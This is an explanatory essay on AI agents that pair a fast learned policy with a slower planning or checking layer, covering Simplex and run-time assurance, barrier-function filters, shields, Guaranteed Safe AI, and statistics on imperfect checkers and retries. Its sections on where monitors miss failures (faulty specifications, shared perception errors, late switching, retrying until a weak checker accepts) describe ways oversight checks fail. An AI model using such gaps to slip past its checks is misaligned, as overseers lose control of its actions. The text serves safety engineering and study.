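# Fast Learned Policies with Separate Planning or Checking Layers in AI Agents: Designs, Reasons and Evidence on Safety

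## What is separated from what, and why

An AI agent is a program that repeatedly observes its surroundings and acts on them. Examples include the programs that control robots and driverless cars, and software assistants that edit files and run commands. Engineers often build an agent in two parts. The fast policy is a learned component, usually a neural network, that turns the latest observation into an action in one quick step. A slow layer is a separate component that takes more time or computation and plans what the fast policy should do, checks what it proposes, or can stop it.

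People who favour the split expect it to make agents fail less often, but it may only change where they fail and leave the failure rate about the same. Telling these outcomes apart requires knowing what each component does, and this often differs between designs with the same name.

### Four arrangements

Suppose a wheeled robot carries parcels from a street gate to the back door of a house, across a yard with a parked van, a flower bed and, on some days, a child on a bicycle. A policy is a rule, a = π(o), that assigns an action a to every observation o. Here o might be the latest camera image, and a might be a steering angle and a speed. A trained network can compute this many times a second without comparing alternatives. Deliberation means comparing alternatives before choosing one. For example, the software works out where the robot would end up if it passed left or right of the van,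 then picks the better route. Verification takes a proposed action and a specification, which is a written or learned statement of what counts as acceptable ("never come within a metre of a person"), and returns only accept or reject.

A planner can sit above the policy and set its goals. *Agent Architectures and Hierarchical Control*, a chapter of a textbook on AI agents, gives the example of a delivery robot. The top layer holds a list of named places to visit. It gives a middle layer the coordinates of the next place and a limit of 200 steps to reach it. The middle layer steers toward the coordinates and turns left whenever a whisker on the robot's front touches something. When the robot arrives or runs out of steps, the top layer moves on to the next place.

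In a design with a checker, the policy chooses each movement, and the checker must approve it before the robot moves. Suppose a robot is in a yard with a bicycle and the policy proposes "forward, fast". If the checker computes that this would bring the robot within a metre of the bicycle, it blocks the movement.

When the policy's action is refused, another action has to replace it, and in many designs a backup controller supplies one. This is a simple controller that its builders trust, perhaps one that can only brake. It also takes over when the robot nears a dangerous state.

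Planning may also take too much computation to run all the time. In that case, the policy controls the agent by default, and the software calls a planner only when needed, such as after ten seconds without progress. The switch rule determines when the software calls a slow layer or when that layer takes over.

| Arrangement | What proposes the movement | What can veto it | When the slow layer runs | What reaches the slow layer |
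|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planner above the policy | Fast policy, towards the planner's goal | Nothing, once the robot is under way | Before the trip and at each stop | The list of stops and a signal that the last leg has ended |
| Checker | Fast policy | The checker | Before every action | The proposed action and some view of the yard |
| Backup controller | Fast policy until the switch, backup controller after it | The switch rule | The switch rule all the time, the backup controller rarely | Position, speed, distance to obstacles |
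| Planner on call | Fast policy by default | The planner, if called | When the switch rule fires | Whatever the designer chose to hand over |

Designs that look alike in the table can also differ in what the slow layer is made of. It may be a set of hand-written rules, a formal model whose properties a program can prove, another learned model, or a person with a stop button. Combinations are common. *Self-Improving Embodied Agents* (Dong, Xia and colleagues, 2026) surveys robots in which a large language model turns safety requirements into logical rules and a separate component enforces them. One of these systems, RoboGuard, grounds its rules with a trusted model that never receives the user's prompts, so a malicious request cannot directly influence the rules. In another, DoReMi, the planner outputs each skill with a condition that must stay true while the skill runs, and a vision-language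 model checks that condition at short intervals.

### Where the split comes from

Roboticists built systems with separate fast and slow parts long before the fast part was learned. In the early 1980s, robot programs usually ran in one direction, from sensors to a model of the world, then to a plan, then to the motors. *On Three-Layer Architectures* (Gat, 1998) describes two ways this went wrong. The world could change during planning, making the plan useless by the time it was finished. And if a step had an unexpected result, the program still carried out the next step, even though it no longer suited the situation. Gat calls the outcome "running researcher syndrome", after the researcher who chases the robot to reach its emergency stop.

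*A Robust Layered Control System for a Mobile Robot* (Brooks, 1986) proposed building a robot's control system in layers, from the bottom up. The lowest layer only avoids contact with objects. Its builders debug it thoroughly and then never alter it. Higher layers add wandering, exploring, map-making and eventually planning, and each can replace signals in the layers below with its own. If a higher layer is late, the lower ones keep running and the robot still behaves sensibly, though less capably.

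The design produced quick, nimble robots, but progress then stalled. According to Gat, there is no record of a flawless run by its most ambitious product, a can-collecting robot called Herbert. Gat suspects that the architecture had no way to manage complexity, because higher layers interfered with the internal workings of lower ones and nobody could design the layers independently. Around 1991, at least three research groups independently developed a compromise that combined a reactive controller, a slow planner (Gat's "deliberator"), and a sequencer between them that selects the controller's behaviour.

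In Gat's contest robot Alfred, an example of that compromise, the fast layer handled safety. A short rule that ran constantly in the controller stopped the robot when an obstacle was close ahead, slowed it when one was further off, and let it speed up again only after several clear readings in a row. People had written this fast layer by hand and could read it. In most of today's agents, the fast layer is a trained network that nobody can read in that way, and the slow layer now guards against its mistakes. Arguments for layering from the 1990s therefore do not automatically apply to these agents.

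The popular terms for this separation come from psychology. Daniel Kahneman popularised the contrast between System 1, which answers 2 + 2 immediately, and System 2, which has to work through 24 × 17. AI engineers have adopted it. Jones (2025), in *Waymo opens up about safety tech as autonomous cars face scrutiny*, reports that the driverless-taxi company Waymo describes its software as using fast- and slow-thinking AI. But Kahneman himself, in *Two Systems in the Mind* (2012), called the two systems "fictitious characters" that belong to no particular part of the brain. He kept the names because people find it easier to think about agents than about abstract types of process.

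Other psychologists doubt that there are two distinct types of thinking. Evans and Stanovich (2013), in *Dual-Process Theories of Higher Cognition*, defend a distinction but drop the "System" labels, which wrongly suggest exactly two mechanisms. They define slow processes as those that need working memory and support hypothetical thinking, and treat speed only as a common correlate. Melnikoff and Bargh (2018), in *The Insidious Number Two*, reply that nobody has shown that the supposed features of each type occur together, and that a theory based on one defining feature that correlates with nothing else makes no predictions. *Cognitive Reflection Enhances Rationality Without Changing the Underlying Cognitive Processes* sets out another view, that the two kinds of thinking differ only in degree.

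None of this applies directly to engineering, because designers build a machine's two parts separately, but the psychology does supply one useful structure. Evans and Stanovich hold that a fast process offers a default response and a slow one may or may not intervene. The planner on call has this structure, and the SOFAI architecture copies it deliberately. Evans and Stanovich also reject the belief that errors come from the fast process and correct answers from the slow one. Engineers can easily adopt that belief along with the vocabulary, but a slow layer can also be wrong.

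### Reasons for the split

The oldest reason for separating the layers is speed. The *Agent Architectures and Hierarchical Control* chapter rejects a single reasoning engine between sensors and motors because reasoning about distant goals is too slow to keep up with obstacles. Gat adds that "fast" and "slow" have meaning only relative to how quickly the surroundings change. If the planner were quick enough, or nothing in the yard moved, the controller could contain the planner, and speed would no longer be a reason for separate layers. Separation can also save compute. If most of the yard is empty paving, running a compute-heavy model at every step brings little benefit.

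The reliability argument assumes that learned components will sometimes be badly wrong, however good they are on average. Srikanth Thirumalai, Waymo's head of onboard software, said in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) that "Even the best AI models with trillions of parameters still hallucinate". Gat had similarly argued about hand-written controllers that, since no algorithm on a real robot works every time, designers should aim for algorithms that always detect their own failures, so that another component can recover.

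Waymo also argues that a separate checking layer makes decisions easier to trace. In a pure end-to-end system, where one network turns camera pixels into steering commands, it is hard to find out how a decision came about, which Waymo (2026) calls the risk of a "black box" failure. Waymo uses a validation layer on board the car to monitor every trajectory the driving model proposes, so an investigator can compare the proposals with the verdicts. But the validation layer is itself AI-based, so the reason for any single verdict may lie inside another network. Waymo also has a commercial interest in this argument because, as Axios points out, its 15-year head start keeps its value if there is no shortcut to self-driving.

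Separation also lets people intervene without retraining anything. The owner of the yard, for example, can add "keep off the flower bed" to a checker's rules. Dong and colleagues describe a comparison that isolates this benefit fairly well. In Safety Chip, a 2024 system, a component outside the planner enforced safety constraints on a four-legged robot, using logical formulas that experts had checked. The robot stayed safe as the number of constraints grew, but not when the same planner received the constraints in its prompt instead. The result depends on the experts' checks, because nothing else in the system would have caught a badly translated formula.

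Another reason for separation is certification. An assessor who cannot establish what a large network will do in every possible yard may still be able to establish that a short program never lets the robot exceed walking pace near an obstacle. The Simplex architecture, which puts a trusted controller behind an untrusted one, depends on this being possible. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI for Autonomous Driving* (2025) similarly calls for safety that is "proven, not just promised". There is no settled view of what a regulator should accept as proof, and Waymo's *Safe to Deploy* (2025) acknowledges that the industry has no consensus on how to build the case for putting a driverless car on the road. Waymo uses twelve criteria to judge whether the remaining risk is acceptably low in practice. A proof about one layer can contribute to that judgment but cannot replace it.

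### The case for one model

An interface between components passes on some information and drops the rest, and the loss can be severe. In the textbook robot, the top layer receives a signal that a leg of the trip has ended, and the published program goes on to the next stop whether the robot arrived or ran out of steps. If somebody has locked the gate, the parcel stays undelivered and the planner has no information from which to work out why. In the chapter, lower layers hide details that are "not essential" to higher ones, so the designer must decide in advance what will be essential. Brooks had already advised designers to rethink the interface or the division itself when the interface begins to rival the parts it connects in complexity. A single model trained as a whole has no such boundary, and training determines what information it keeps.

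Waymo reports that it has reduced the number of separate models in its cars to benefit from the same scaling that improved language models. It objects only to merging everything into one model.

Results from 2026 have considerably strengthened the case for using a single model without separate layers. Dong and colleagues report that on 16 robot tasks that depend on memory, OpenAI's general-purpose model GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 92.1% of test episodes while keeping the whole episode in its context. A hierarchical system with a trained policy succeeded in 79.1%, and human players using an idealised set of skills in 90.5%. The two systems also differ in model and memory, so the 13-point gap between them cannot be attributed to the layers alone. A result on the RoboDojo benchmark is more relevant to checking. Astra reached 81.9% there when allowed up to ten times the prescribed number of steps.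 The extra steps alone roughly tripled its success, because the model detected failed actions and tried again without a separate checker.

Both figures count completed tasks, and the RoboDojo score rewards a second attempt. But a second attempt can't undo the harm if the robot has already hit the child on the bicycle. A model that issues each movement itself also makes the robot wait at every step, and Dong and colleagues find that precision and dynamic control are still weak. By Gat's measure, such a system is fast enough for a yard where little moves. The evidence therefore favours a single model for completing tasks, but leaves open whether it is also better at avoiding rare, irreversible actions.

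### What it means for a failure to move

Suppose that the fast policy alone would cause 10 collisions in 1,000 crossings of the yard. Engineers add a checker with a miss rate of 20%, meaning that it lets through a fifth of the bad actions. It stops 8 collisions and misses 2. Suppose also that its emergency stops sometimes leave the robot standing in the driveway, where the van reverses into it 3 times in 1,000 crossings. The total is now 5. In symbols, if p is the number of failures the policy would cause alone, m the miss rate and n the number of new failures that the added parts bring with them, the agent fails

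p × m + n

times. Separation has reduced failures when this is smaller than p, and here it has, from 10 to 5. But 3 of the remaining 5 are failures that have moved: they arise in a component or a situation that the original design did not have. Had n been 8, the whole gain would have gone. The checker's own log would look the same in either case, with 8 bad actions out of 10 blocked, which is why a count of blocked actions cannot settle whether the agent became safer.

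The cause of a failure can also move while the type of accident stays the same. For example, a collision that the policy would once have caused may now result from the checker's rules or the timing of a handover, so improving the policy's training may no longer be the best remedy. Failures can reappear in five places.

1. The specification. A checker enforces what somebody wrote down or trained into it. A rule about distance from people does nothing about a garden hose across the path. Dong and colleagues conclude that rule-based guards protect only as far as the rules are right, and their example is a hammer, which the rules must recognise as a potential weapon before they can restrict it.

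2. The shared perception or model of the world. If policy and checker use the same camera, and glare hides a glass door, both will treat the way as clear. These are correlated errors: mistakes that two components make on the same cases more often than chance would predict. Sonar gave early robots the same trouble, because smooth walls reflected the pulse away and seemed to vanish. Alfred did have one sense independent of sonar, the current drawn by its drive motors, but that revealed a collision only after it had begun.

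3. The switch rule. Monitoring during a task can break down in three separate ways, by the account of Dong and colleagues: the condition being watched may not cover the failure, the violation may come to light too late, or no recovery may remain by then. One monitor they review misses any failure that involves no visible displacement.

4. The fallback. Refusing an action commits the agent to some other action, and stopping is not always harmless or even available. The textbook's delivery robot cannot stop at all. Gat found that simply halting Alfred after a collision would have kept its drive mechanism under strain, so the safety rule had to back the robot away.

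5. The people involved. Somebody writes the rules, answers when the robot asks for help, approves or refuses its requests, and takes the controls when everything else has given up. Such a person may be tired, badly informed or several metres behind, like the researcher running after the robot to reach its stop button.

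## What can be proved about a policy with a trusted backup controller

For one family of designs, engineers can prove before the agent moves that no bad action will get through, which makes the miss rate m in the formula above zero. The proof depends on a simple backup controller, a correct description of how the machine moves, and several other assumptions, any of which may be false in operation. It does not depend on the fast policy, which can therefore be a neural network that nobody understands.

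### The Simplex architecture

The Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha described in a 2001 article, combines two algorithms so that a system has the safety of one and the features of the other (Crenshaw, 2008, *Architecture Reference Models for Early Safety Analysis*). Sha illustrates it with sorting in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*. Suppose programmers have a slow sorting program that they have proved correct and a fast one that is too complicated to prove correct. They let the fast program rearrange the items on a list, but not add, delete or change any. A short routine then checks that the output is in order. If it isn't, or if the fast program misses its deadline, the slow program sorts the list instead. The result is correct whatever the fast program does, and Sha points out that even a person could take its place.

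A steering command is harder to check than a list, because often nobody can tell from the command whether it is right. Sha therefore proposes a weaker test, which checks whether the simple controller could still keep the machine stable after the command. The system rejects the command if there is any doubt and otherwise carries it out, even if it is a poor one. Sha's example is the Boeing 777, which has elaborate control software for normal flight and a secondary controller based on 747 control laws that had been in use for over 25 years. The elaborate software should keep the aircraft within the range of conditions that the secondary controller can handle.

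*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022) presents Simplex as one member of a wider family called run time assurance. The paper distinguishes two sets of states. The allowed set contains every state in which nothing bad has happened yet. A car two feet from a wall and moving toward it at 100 miles per hour is still in this set but about to leave it. The safe set is smaller and contains only the states from which the backup controller can keep the machine in the allowed set forever. Yang, Islam and colleagues call the safe set the recoverable region, and finding it is a key step in writing the switch rule.

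With these pieces in place, each step of the agent's operation goes as follows.

1. The fast policy proposes an action.
2. A monitor computes the state that the action would lead to.
3. If that state is in the safe set, the action goes ahead.
4. If not, the backup controller acts instead.

The guarantee is proved by induction. Write S for the safe set, x for the current state, and F(x, a) for the state that follows if the machine takes action a in x. The machine starts inside S. Suppose x is in S at any given step. If F(x, a) is also in S, the monitor lets the action through. Otherwise the backup controller acts, and by the definition of S the next state is still in S. So the machine never leaves S. The argument holds for every possible a, which lets engineers retrain or replace the fast policy without redoing the proof. Hobbs and colleagues note that in commercial aviation the threshold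 for an "extremely improbable" failure is about one in a billion flight hours. Nobody can establish by testing that a large neural network meets that threshold, so a proof that doesn't depend on the network matters a great deal there.

Computing S in advance is possible for simple machines but soon becomes intractable as the number of variables grows. The monitor can instead simulate the backup manoeuvre for some seconds, starting from the state that the proposed action would produce. It accepts the action only if the simulated machine stays in the allowed set and ends somewhere known to be safe, such as parked, circling (for an aircraft) or in a stable orbit (for a spacecraft). The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System on F-16 fighters uses this method, and its only manoeuvre is to roll the wings level and pull up. In May 2016 it pulled an unconscious student pilot's aircraft out of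 a dive.

Checking escape routes in simulation removes the need to verify the backup controller in advance. If the controller fails to find a new escape route, the machine follows the last one that passed the check, so even a neural network can propose the routes. However, the simulation's predictions have to be accurate, and prediction errors tend to grow with the length of the simulated manoeuvre.

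### A car, a van and 50 metres

A car is travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h) towards a stationary van. Its brakes take 0.5 s to respond and then slow it by 5 m/s². It covers 20 × 0.5 = 10 m before the brakes respond and 20² / (2 × 5) = 40 m afterwards, so it needs 50 m to stop. More generally, the safe set contains every combination of gap d and speed v for which

d ≥ 0.5v + v² / (2 × 5).

Suppose the monitor runs ten times a second and the gap is 53 m. The policy proposes to hold its speed. That would leave 51 m, which is enough, so the monitor accepts. The policy then proposes the same thing again. This would leave 49 m, so the monitor refuses and the backup controller brakes. The car stops 1 m short of the van. (From then on, the monitor has to treat the brake command as part of the state. Otherwise it would count the car as lost at 41 m, when the brakes are just about to respond.)

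On a wet road where the tyres can deliver only 2.5 m/s², the car needs 10 + 20² / (2 × 2.5) = 90 m to stop. The monitor still uses 5 m/s², so it makes the same decisions as before, and the car hits the van at about 14 m/s. The induction is still valid, but one of its premises, that the backup controller can keep the car inside S, is false on this road.

The designer could assume 2.5 m/s² at all times. The guarantee would then cover the wet road too, but on a dry road the car would brake 90 m from the van when 50 m would be enough. If the car's cameras could see only 50 m ahead, it could never exceed about 14.6 m/s. A designer can therefore make an assumption safer by accepting more false alarms or a slower car.

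### Changing the action instead of replacing it

A simple switch leaves the policy in full control until the car reaches the boundary, when the backup controller takes over and brakes as hard as it can. Hobbs and colleagues warn that control can flip back and forth between the two near the boundary, which wears out machinery and makes the ride unpleasant. Another design changes the policy's action only as much as safety requires.

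Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, explain the usual way to do this. A control barrier function h(x) measures how much margin is left. It is positive inside the safe set, zero on the boundary and negative outside. At each moment, a filter takes the policy's proposed action p and solves this problem:

minimise ½‖a − p‖² over all actions a,

subject to ḣ(x, a) ≥ −α(h(x)).

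Here ḣ(x, a) is the rate at which the margin would change under action a. The designer chooses α, an increasing function with α(0) = 0. The constraint lets the margin shrink quickly far from the boundary but not at all on it. If the policy's action satisfies the constraint, the filter leaves it unchanged.

For the car, ignore the brake delay and take h = 10d − v², which is zero when the gap exactly equals the braking distance. If a is the car's acceleration, then ḣ = −2v(5 + a). With α(h) = h, the constraint becomes

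a ≤ −5 + h / 2v.

At 20 m/s, this allows no acceleration 60 m from the van, requires braking at 2.5 m/s² at 50 m, and requires the full 5 m/s² at 40 m. A switch would do nothing until 40 m. When Hobbs and colleagues simulated both methods on a vehicle approaching a wall, the two protected much the same set of states, but the filter was slightly more cautious.

Ames and colleagues prove that any sufficiently smooth controller that obeys the constraint keeps the machine in the safe set. If noise or a modelling error pushes the machine out, the same constraint drives it back, which a bare switch does not necessarily do. Conversely, they prove that if some controller can keep the machine inside a closed and bounded set defined by h, then, under a mild condition on h, some choice of α satisfies the constraint. The method can therefore protect any such set that another method could.

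The simplest version assumes unlimited braking and steering force. With real limits, there may be no available action that satisfies the constraint. One remedy that Ames and colleagues describe is to define the margin h(x) as the smallest clearance the car would ever have if it began a backup manoeuvre now. The backup action then always satisfies the constraint inside the safe set. This version of the filter still relies on a backup controller, but uses it to calculate the margin and may never need to hand over control.

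### Shields for discrete choices

Barrier functions suit machines that move continuously. For agents that choose among separate actions, such as opening or closing a valve, *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) describes a checker called a shield. The paper treats safety as a game between the agent and its surroundings. The surroundings move, the agent responds, and the agent loses if it ever breaks the specification. An algorithm computes the winning region, the set of positions from which the agent can avoid ever losing, whatever the surroundings do. This region corresponds to the safe set S. The shield permits exactly the actions certain to lead back into the winning region.

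The paper's example is a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres. When the valve is open, between 1 and 2 litres flow in each second, and between 0 and 1 litre flows out. The tank must never overflow or run dry, and each valve setting has to last at least three seconds. The resulting game has 602 states. The shield blocks opening the valve when the level is above 93 litres, because three seconds at 2 litres per second could add 6 litres. The algorithm derived this limit, which is not in the specification, by looking ahead.

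A shield can give the policy a list of safe actions to choose from, or it can replace the policy's choice if that choice is unsafe. Replacement works with a policy that is already trained, although Alshiekh and colleagues also use shields during training. *Follow the STARs* (2025) points out that developers can also change a separate shield without retraining the policy.

Alshiekh and colleagues prove that their shield is correct and that it interferes as little as possible. It blocks an action only if that action could lead to a violation in some environment consistent with the model. In the proof of correctness, the construction counts the game as won if the real tank does something that the model rules out. This is reasonable, since no strategy can be expected to cope with every imaginable tank, but it means that the proof remains valid even if the model is wrong.

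### Which assumptions fail first

All these methods are sound checkers, meaning that if their assumptions hold, they never accept an action that breaks the specification. There are five assumptions for the car.

| Assumption | What it means for the car | If it is false and the car begins braking 50 m from the van |
|---|---|---|
| Dynamics | The tyres can slow the car by 5 m/s² | At 2.5 m/s², it hits the van at 14 m/s |
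| State estimate | The measured gap is the real gap | If the real gap is 45 m, it hits the van at 7 m/s |
| Timing | The brakes respond within 0.5 s | If they take 1 s, it hits the van at 10 m/s |
| Backup | Full braking works and does no harm | If the brakes fail, it hits the van at 20 m/s; if they work, a lorry may hit it from behind |
| Specification | Avoiding the van is all that matters | It stops in time, on a level crossing |

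Engineers can measure brakes and tyres and leave a margin for wear. But *Safe Controller Synthesis Using Lyapunov-based Barriers for Linear Hybrid Systems* (Adhikary and Dey, 2026) objects that existing methods for designing backup controllers do not consider a real-time deadline for correcting the machine's course. Sha adds that a fault in the complex program must not be able to corrupt the simple one.

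The state estimate is much less reliable when it comes from a camera. The proof assumes that the state x is known, but a camera supplies only an image, and usually a second neural network turns it into distances and speeds. If that network misses the van, the monitor will let the car accelerate. Crenshaw dealt with a small version of this problem in a laboratory where cameras tracked model cars, which sometimes collided. A redesign based on Simplex raised the share of correctly reported cars to at least 99% in trials. It also made the vision software report a confidence level, so that other components could stop a car whose position was uncertain. This does not help when the software reports a wrong position with high confidence.

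The dynamics assumption is harder to satisfy in a crowd, because the model must cover people as well as the car. The standard approach is to replace a single prediction with a range. Hobbs and colleagues add a disturbance term to the equations and require the constraint to hold for every value the disturbance might take. A car travelling at 20 m/s takes 4.5 s to stop, and in that time someone walking at 1.5 m/s covers nearly 7 m. To keep its guarantee, the car must allow for the possibility that anyone within 7 m of its path, and up to 50 m ahead, will step in front of it. On a busy street that rules out driving at 20 m/s. At 5 m/s the distances fall to about 2 m and 5 m, so the car can still move slowly. The designer can instead assume that people on the pavement will stay there, which allows a normal speed but makes the proof depend on how pedestrians behave.

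The specification is also harder to write for a street than for a tank. Even the F-16 system, which has one simple aim, needs exceptions so that it doesn't pull up when the pilot is landing or refuelling in mid-air. A system with several aims may find that they conflict. Hobbs and colleagues describe aircraft with separate monitors for hitting the ground and for entering forbidden airspace. If both are imminent, one such design avoids the ground first and may enter the forbidden airspace. A car with a child ahead and a cyclist close behind has the same problem, and a proof that it can avoid either one alone does not show that it can avoid both.

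Hobbs and colleagues advise against using run time assurance when a simple controller could do the whole job, because it adds cost, complexity, and hardware and software that can fail. In the formula, failures of this added hardware and software are part of n, and proving that m is zero does not reduce them.

### Safe now, but unable to finish

An agent can obey its safety rules and still fail its task. A delivery robot that never leaves the gate satisfies any rule against collisions, and a vehicle can drive safely down a road that makes its task impossible. Tsai and Hariri (2026), in *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving*, tested whether a monitor could catch this kind of mistake.

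The researchers used a highway simulator in which a car had to pass certain checkpoints, stay out of restricted areas and reach a goal before its fuel budget ran out. They inserted faults into the planner's high-level commands that could, for example, make the car skip a checkpoint or take a route that used too much fuel. A monitor simulated each command several steps ahead. If it predicted that the car would be in danger or unable to complete its mission, a fallback controller slowed the car and kept it in its lane. The researchers compared six set-ups, with 108 simulated runs of each.

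With no monitor, the car completed 44% of its missions. It also completed 44% with a Simplex monitor that checked only driving safety and, as expected from its specification, detected none of the faulty missions. A monitor that checked the mission rules but did not look ahead detected faults in 41% of runs, yet the car still completed 44% of missions because the monitor often intervened too late. With the look-ahead monitor, the car completed 73%, plus or minus 8 percentage points. In a smaller test of 36 runs per set-up, in which a trained neural network issued the commands, success rose from 28% to 75%.

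The improvement is large, but the conditions were favourable. The researchers chose both the faults and the rules, so the monitor checked for exactly the kinds of mistake they had inserted. They also used only three road layouts. In runs without faults, the monitor rejected 8% of good commands at the look-ahead they recommend. That figure is rough, since the reported success rates suggest only about six runs per setting.

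The fallback controller had stepped in during all 30 of the remaining failures, and in 24 of them the car also broke the basic driving-safety limits. The monitor's design helps to explain this. In the simulation-based version of Simplex, the monitor checks that the backup manoeuvre would end in a known safe state. Tsai and Hariri's monitor instead simulates the planner's own command for a fixed number of steps, and does not check that the fallback could rescue the car afterwards. The induction depends on that check, so their results are experimental evidence and do not guarantee safety.

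### Extending the idea to general AI

The car's state consists of a few numbers, and hitting a van is easy to define. The state and possible harms of an AI system that writes software or negotiates contracts are harder to describe. In 2024, David Dalrymple and colleagues proposed seeking similar guarantees for such systems, an approach they called Guaranteed Safe AI. A world model describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect the world, and a specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier then produces a proof, which others can audit, that the system meets the specification according to the world model. The proof may limit the probability of harm instead of ruling harm out. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency adopted a version of the idea in its £59 million Safeguarded AI programme.

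The main objection is that nobody has such a world model. When an AI agent emails a supplier, the effects depend on who reads the email, what they believe and whom they tell, and no equation for the next state covers that. The specification is just as difficult to write. "Do not cause serious harm" has to become a condition on the variables in the model, and if the model has no variable for a person's trust or health, the condition cannot protect either. Better tools for writing proofs would help the verifier but do little for either problem.

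One reply is to limit what the system can do, so that the model can stay small. Sha gives the example of a patient who controls a morphine pump after surgery. Nobody can verify the patient, but engineers have to certify that the pump is safe whatever the patient does. A cap on the hourly dose provides much of this assurance, and it requires a model of the drug but not of the patient's mind. The same approach might work for an AI system that adjusts a power grid within fixed limits. It is much less promising for a general assistant with internet access, which is useful because it can do so many different things.

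Another reply is that the model doesn't have to be exact, because it can include a range of possible outcomes. But if the range is wide enough to be certain to include the truth, the monitor may reject nearly every action, as in the crowded street example. A written model still has an advantage over a network's unexplained judgement, because others can inspect and challenge its assumptions, but this falls well short of a guarantee about the world.

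The deep learning researcher Yoshua Bengio has proposed a guardrail that relies on prediction more than on formal proof. A separate AI system, trained to explain and predict but not to pursue goals, would estimate the probability that an agent's proposed action will cause a specified harm. The guardrail would block the action if the estimate were too high. Bengio argues that the predictor would have no reason to help a dangerous agent because it has no goals. In June 2025 he launched a non-profit, LawZero, to develop the idea.

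To handle such a system's doubt about its own model, Bengio and colleagues also look for a cautious explanation that is still plausible given the evidence. Suppose the guardrail assigns a 95% probability to a dry road and 5% to a wet one, and the car will certainly crash if the road is wet. Averaging gives a 5% risk of a crash, which a careless threshold might allow. A cautious rule that counts a 5% possibility as plausible would assume the road is wet and refuse. This protects the car only if the system includes a wet road among its possible explanations. For an AI agent in an unfamiliar situation, the correct explanation may be missing, or the system may wrongly give it almost no weight.

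Both proposals also need a backup. For a software agent, doing nothing is often enough, but an agent that stops halfway through moving a hospital's records to a new database may leave them unusable. Designers would have to work out in which states it is safe to stop, and that again requires a model of the agent's surroundings.

Work on run time assurance in 2026 suggests that its methods are still limited. Adhikary and Dey design backup controllers for systems that follow linear equations within each of several modes. Tsai and Hariri handle richer goals, but in a simulator and without a proof. Bengio's guardrail could in principle cover much more than either, because it would learn its model instead of relying on engineers to write one. But its verdict would be a trained network's estimate, so its developers could no longer prove that its miss rate is zero and would have to measure it.

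## How much an imperfect checker removes: base rates, retries and shared errors

Knowing a checker's miss rate isn't enough to work out how many bad actions will get past it, because that also depends on how often the policy proposes them. Let p be the share of the policy's proposals that are bad (a share now, where earlier it was a count), m the miss rate, and f the false-alarm rate, which is the share of good proposals that the checker blocks. Of all proposals, a fraction p·m is bad and passes, and a fraction (1 − p)(1 − f) is good and passes. The bad share of what passes is therefore

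p·m / (p·m + (1 − p)(1 − f)).

Suppose an agent proposes 10,000 actions, with p = 0.01, m = 0.2 and f = 0.01. The checker blocks 80 of the 100 bad actions and 99 of the 9,900 good ones. Bad actions fall from 1% of those proposed to about 0.2% of those that pass, but more than half of the 179 blocks are mistakes. This happens even though the checker blocks only 1% of good actions, because there are 99 times as many good actions as bad ones.

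The table shows what the same checker does for a worse policy and a better one.

| Bad share of 10,000 proposals | Bad actions that pass | Good actions blocked | Share of blocks that are mistakes | Bad share of what passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 200 | 90 | 10% | 2.2% |
| 1% | 20 | 99 | 55% | 0.20% |
| 0.1% | 2 | 100 | 93% | 0.02% |

False alarms affect safety as well as convenience, because a refusal can itself cause a failure, as when the delivery robot stops in the driveway. Suppose each refusal has a probability h of causing a failure as serious as the ones the checker prevents. At p = 0.01, the checker prevents 80 failures and causes 179h, so it makes the agent safer if h is below about 45%. If the policy is ten times better, the checker prevents only 8 failures and causes 108h, so h has to be below about 7%. If h is between these two values, the checker makes the agent with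 the worse policy safer but the one with the better policy more dangerous.

### Trying again until the checker accepts

A car has to do something at once when its checker refuses an action, but an agent that writes code can usually discard the rejected draft and write another. Suppose every draft has the same p, m and f. Each try then ends with a wrong draft passing, a right draft passing, or a rejection that puts the agent back where it started. Rejections take time, but they don't change the share of wrong drafts among those that pass, however many tries the agent makes.

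With m = 0.2 and f = 0.01, that share is about 17% if the policy is wrong half the time and about 65% if it is wrong nine times in ten. If b is the bad share and r the probability that the checker rejects a draft, the probability of ending up with a right draft within N tries is

(1 − b)(1 − rᴺ).

This can never exceed 1 − b. With one try, the policy that is wrong nine times in ten gives a right draft 10% of the time, a wrong draft that passes 18% of the time, and a rejected draft 72% of the time. Ten tries raise the chance of ending with a right draft to 34% and the chance of ending with a wrong one to 62%, so if rejected drafts do no harm, most of the outcomes the extra tries add are harmful.

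Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, tested this on two sets of short programming tasks. Language models wrote between 50 and 1,000 programs for each task. The researchers accepted programs that passed the tasks' ordinary unit tests, which compare a program's output on sample inputs with the right answer, then ran those programs through a much larger set of hidden tests. One accepted program was supposed to pick out the positive numbers in a list but also cut off their decimals. It had passed because the ordinary tests used only whole numbers.

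The weaker a model was, the larger the share of its accepted programs that failed the hidden tests. In many cases, an accepted program from a weak model was less likely to be correct than a single unchecked program from GPT-4o, a stronger model of the time, and no number of retries could have closed that gap.

The share of accepted drafts that are wrong can also rise with the number of tries, because some tasks are harder than others. Suppose the policy is wrong 10% of the time on half of its tasks and 90% of the time on the other half. After one try, 17% of accepted drafts are wrong, the same as for a policy that is wrong half the time on every task. The agent soon finishes the easy tasks, so its later tries go to the hard ones. With unlimited tries, 33% of accepted drafts are wrong.

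To find out when an agent should give up, Stroebl and colleagues gave one point for a correct program, nothing if no program passed the checker, and a penalty for a wrong program that passed. With a penalty of four points, submitting an accepted program raises the expected score only if fewer than one in five accepted programs are wrong. At that penalty, the best limit was five tries or fewer for all four models, even when computation was free. With a high enough penalty, it was best not to try at all. When the penalty was low, the best limit varied a lot between models, and the researchers could not explain why.

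Later work confirms the ceiling and shows how much tasks vary in difficulty. In *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, Iyengar (2026) derives a more general form of the formula above. In the data he analyses, a small Llama model solved competition maths problems 27% of the time on average. If every problem had been equally hard, ten tries would have produced at least one right answer for 96% of them. The actual figure was 61%, because the model almost never solved 44 of the 128 problems.

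Iyengar also measured the effect of false alarms when the agent cannot retry. A coding agent fixed 32.5% of a set of real software faults in one attempt. When a language model had to approve each fix, the figure dropped to 25.1% because the checker rejected some correct fixes.

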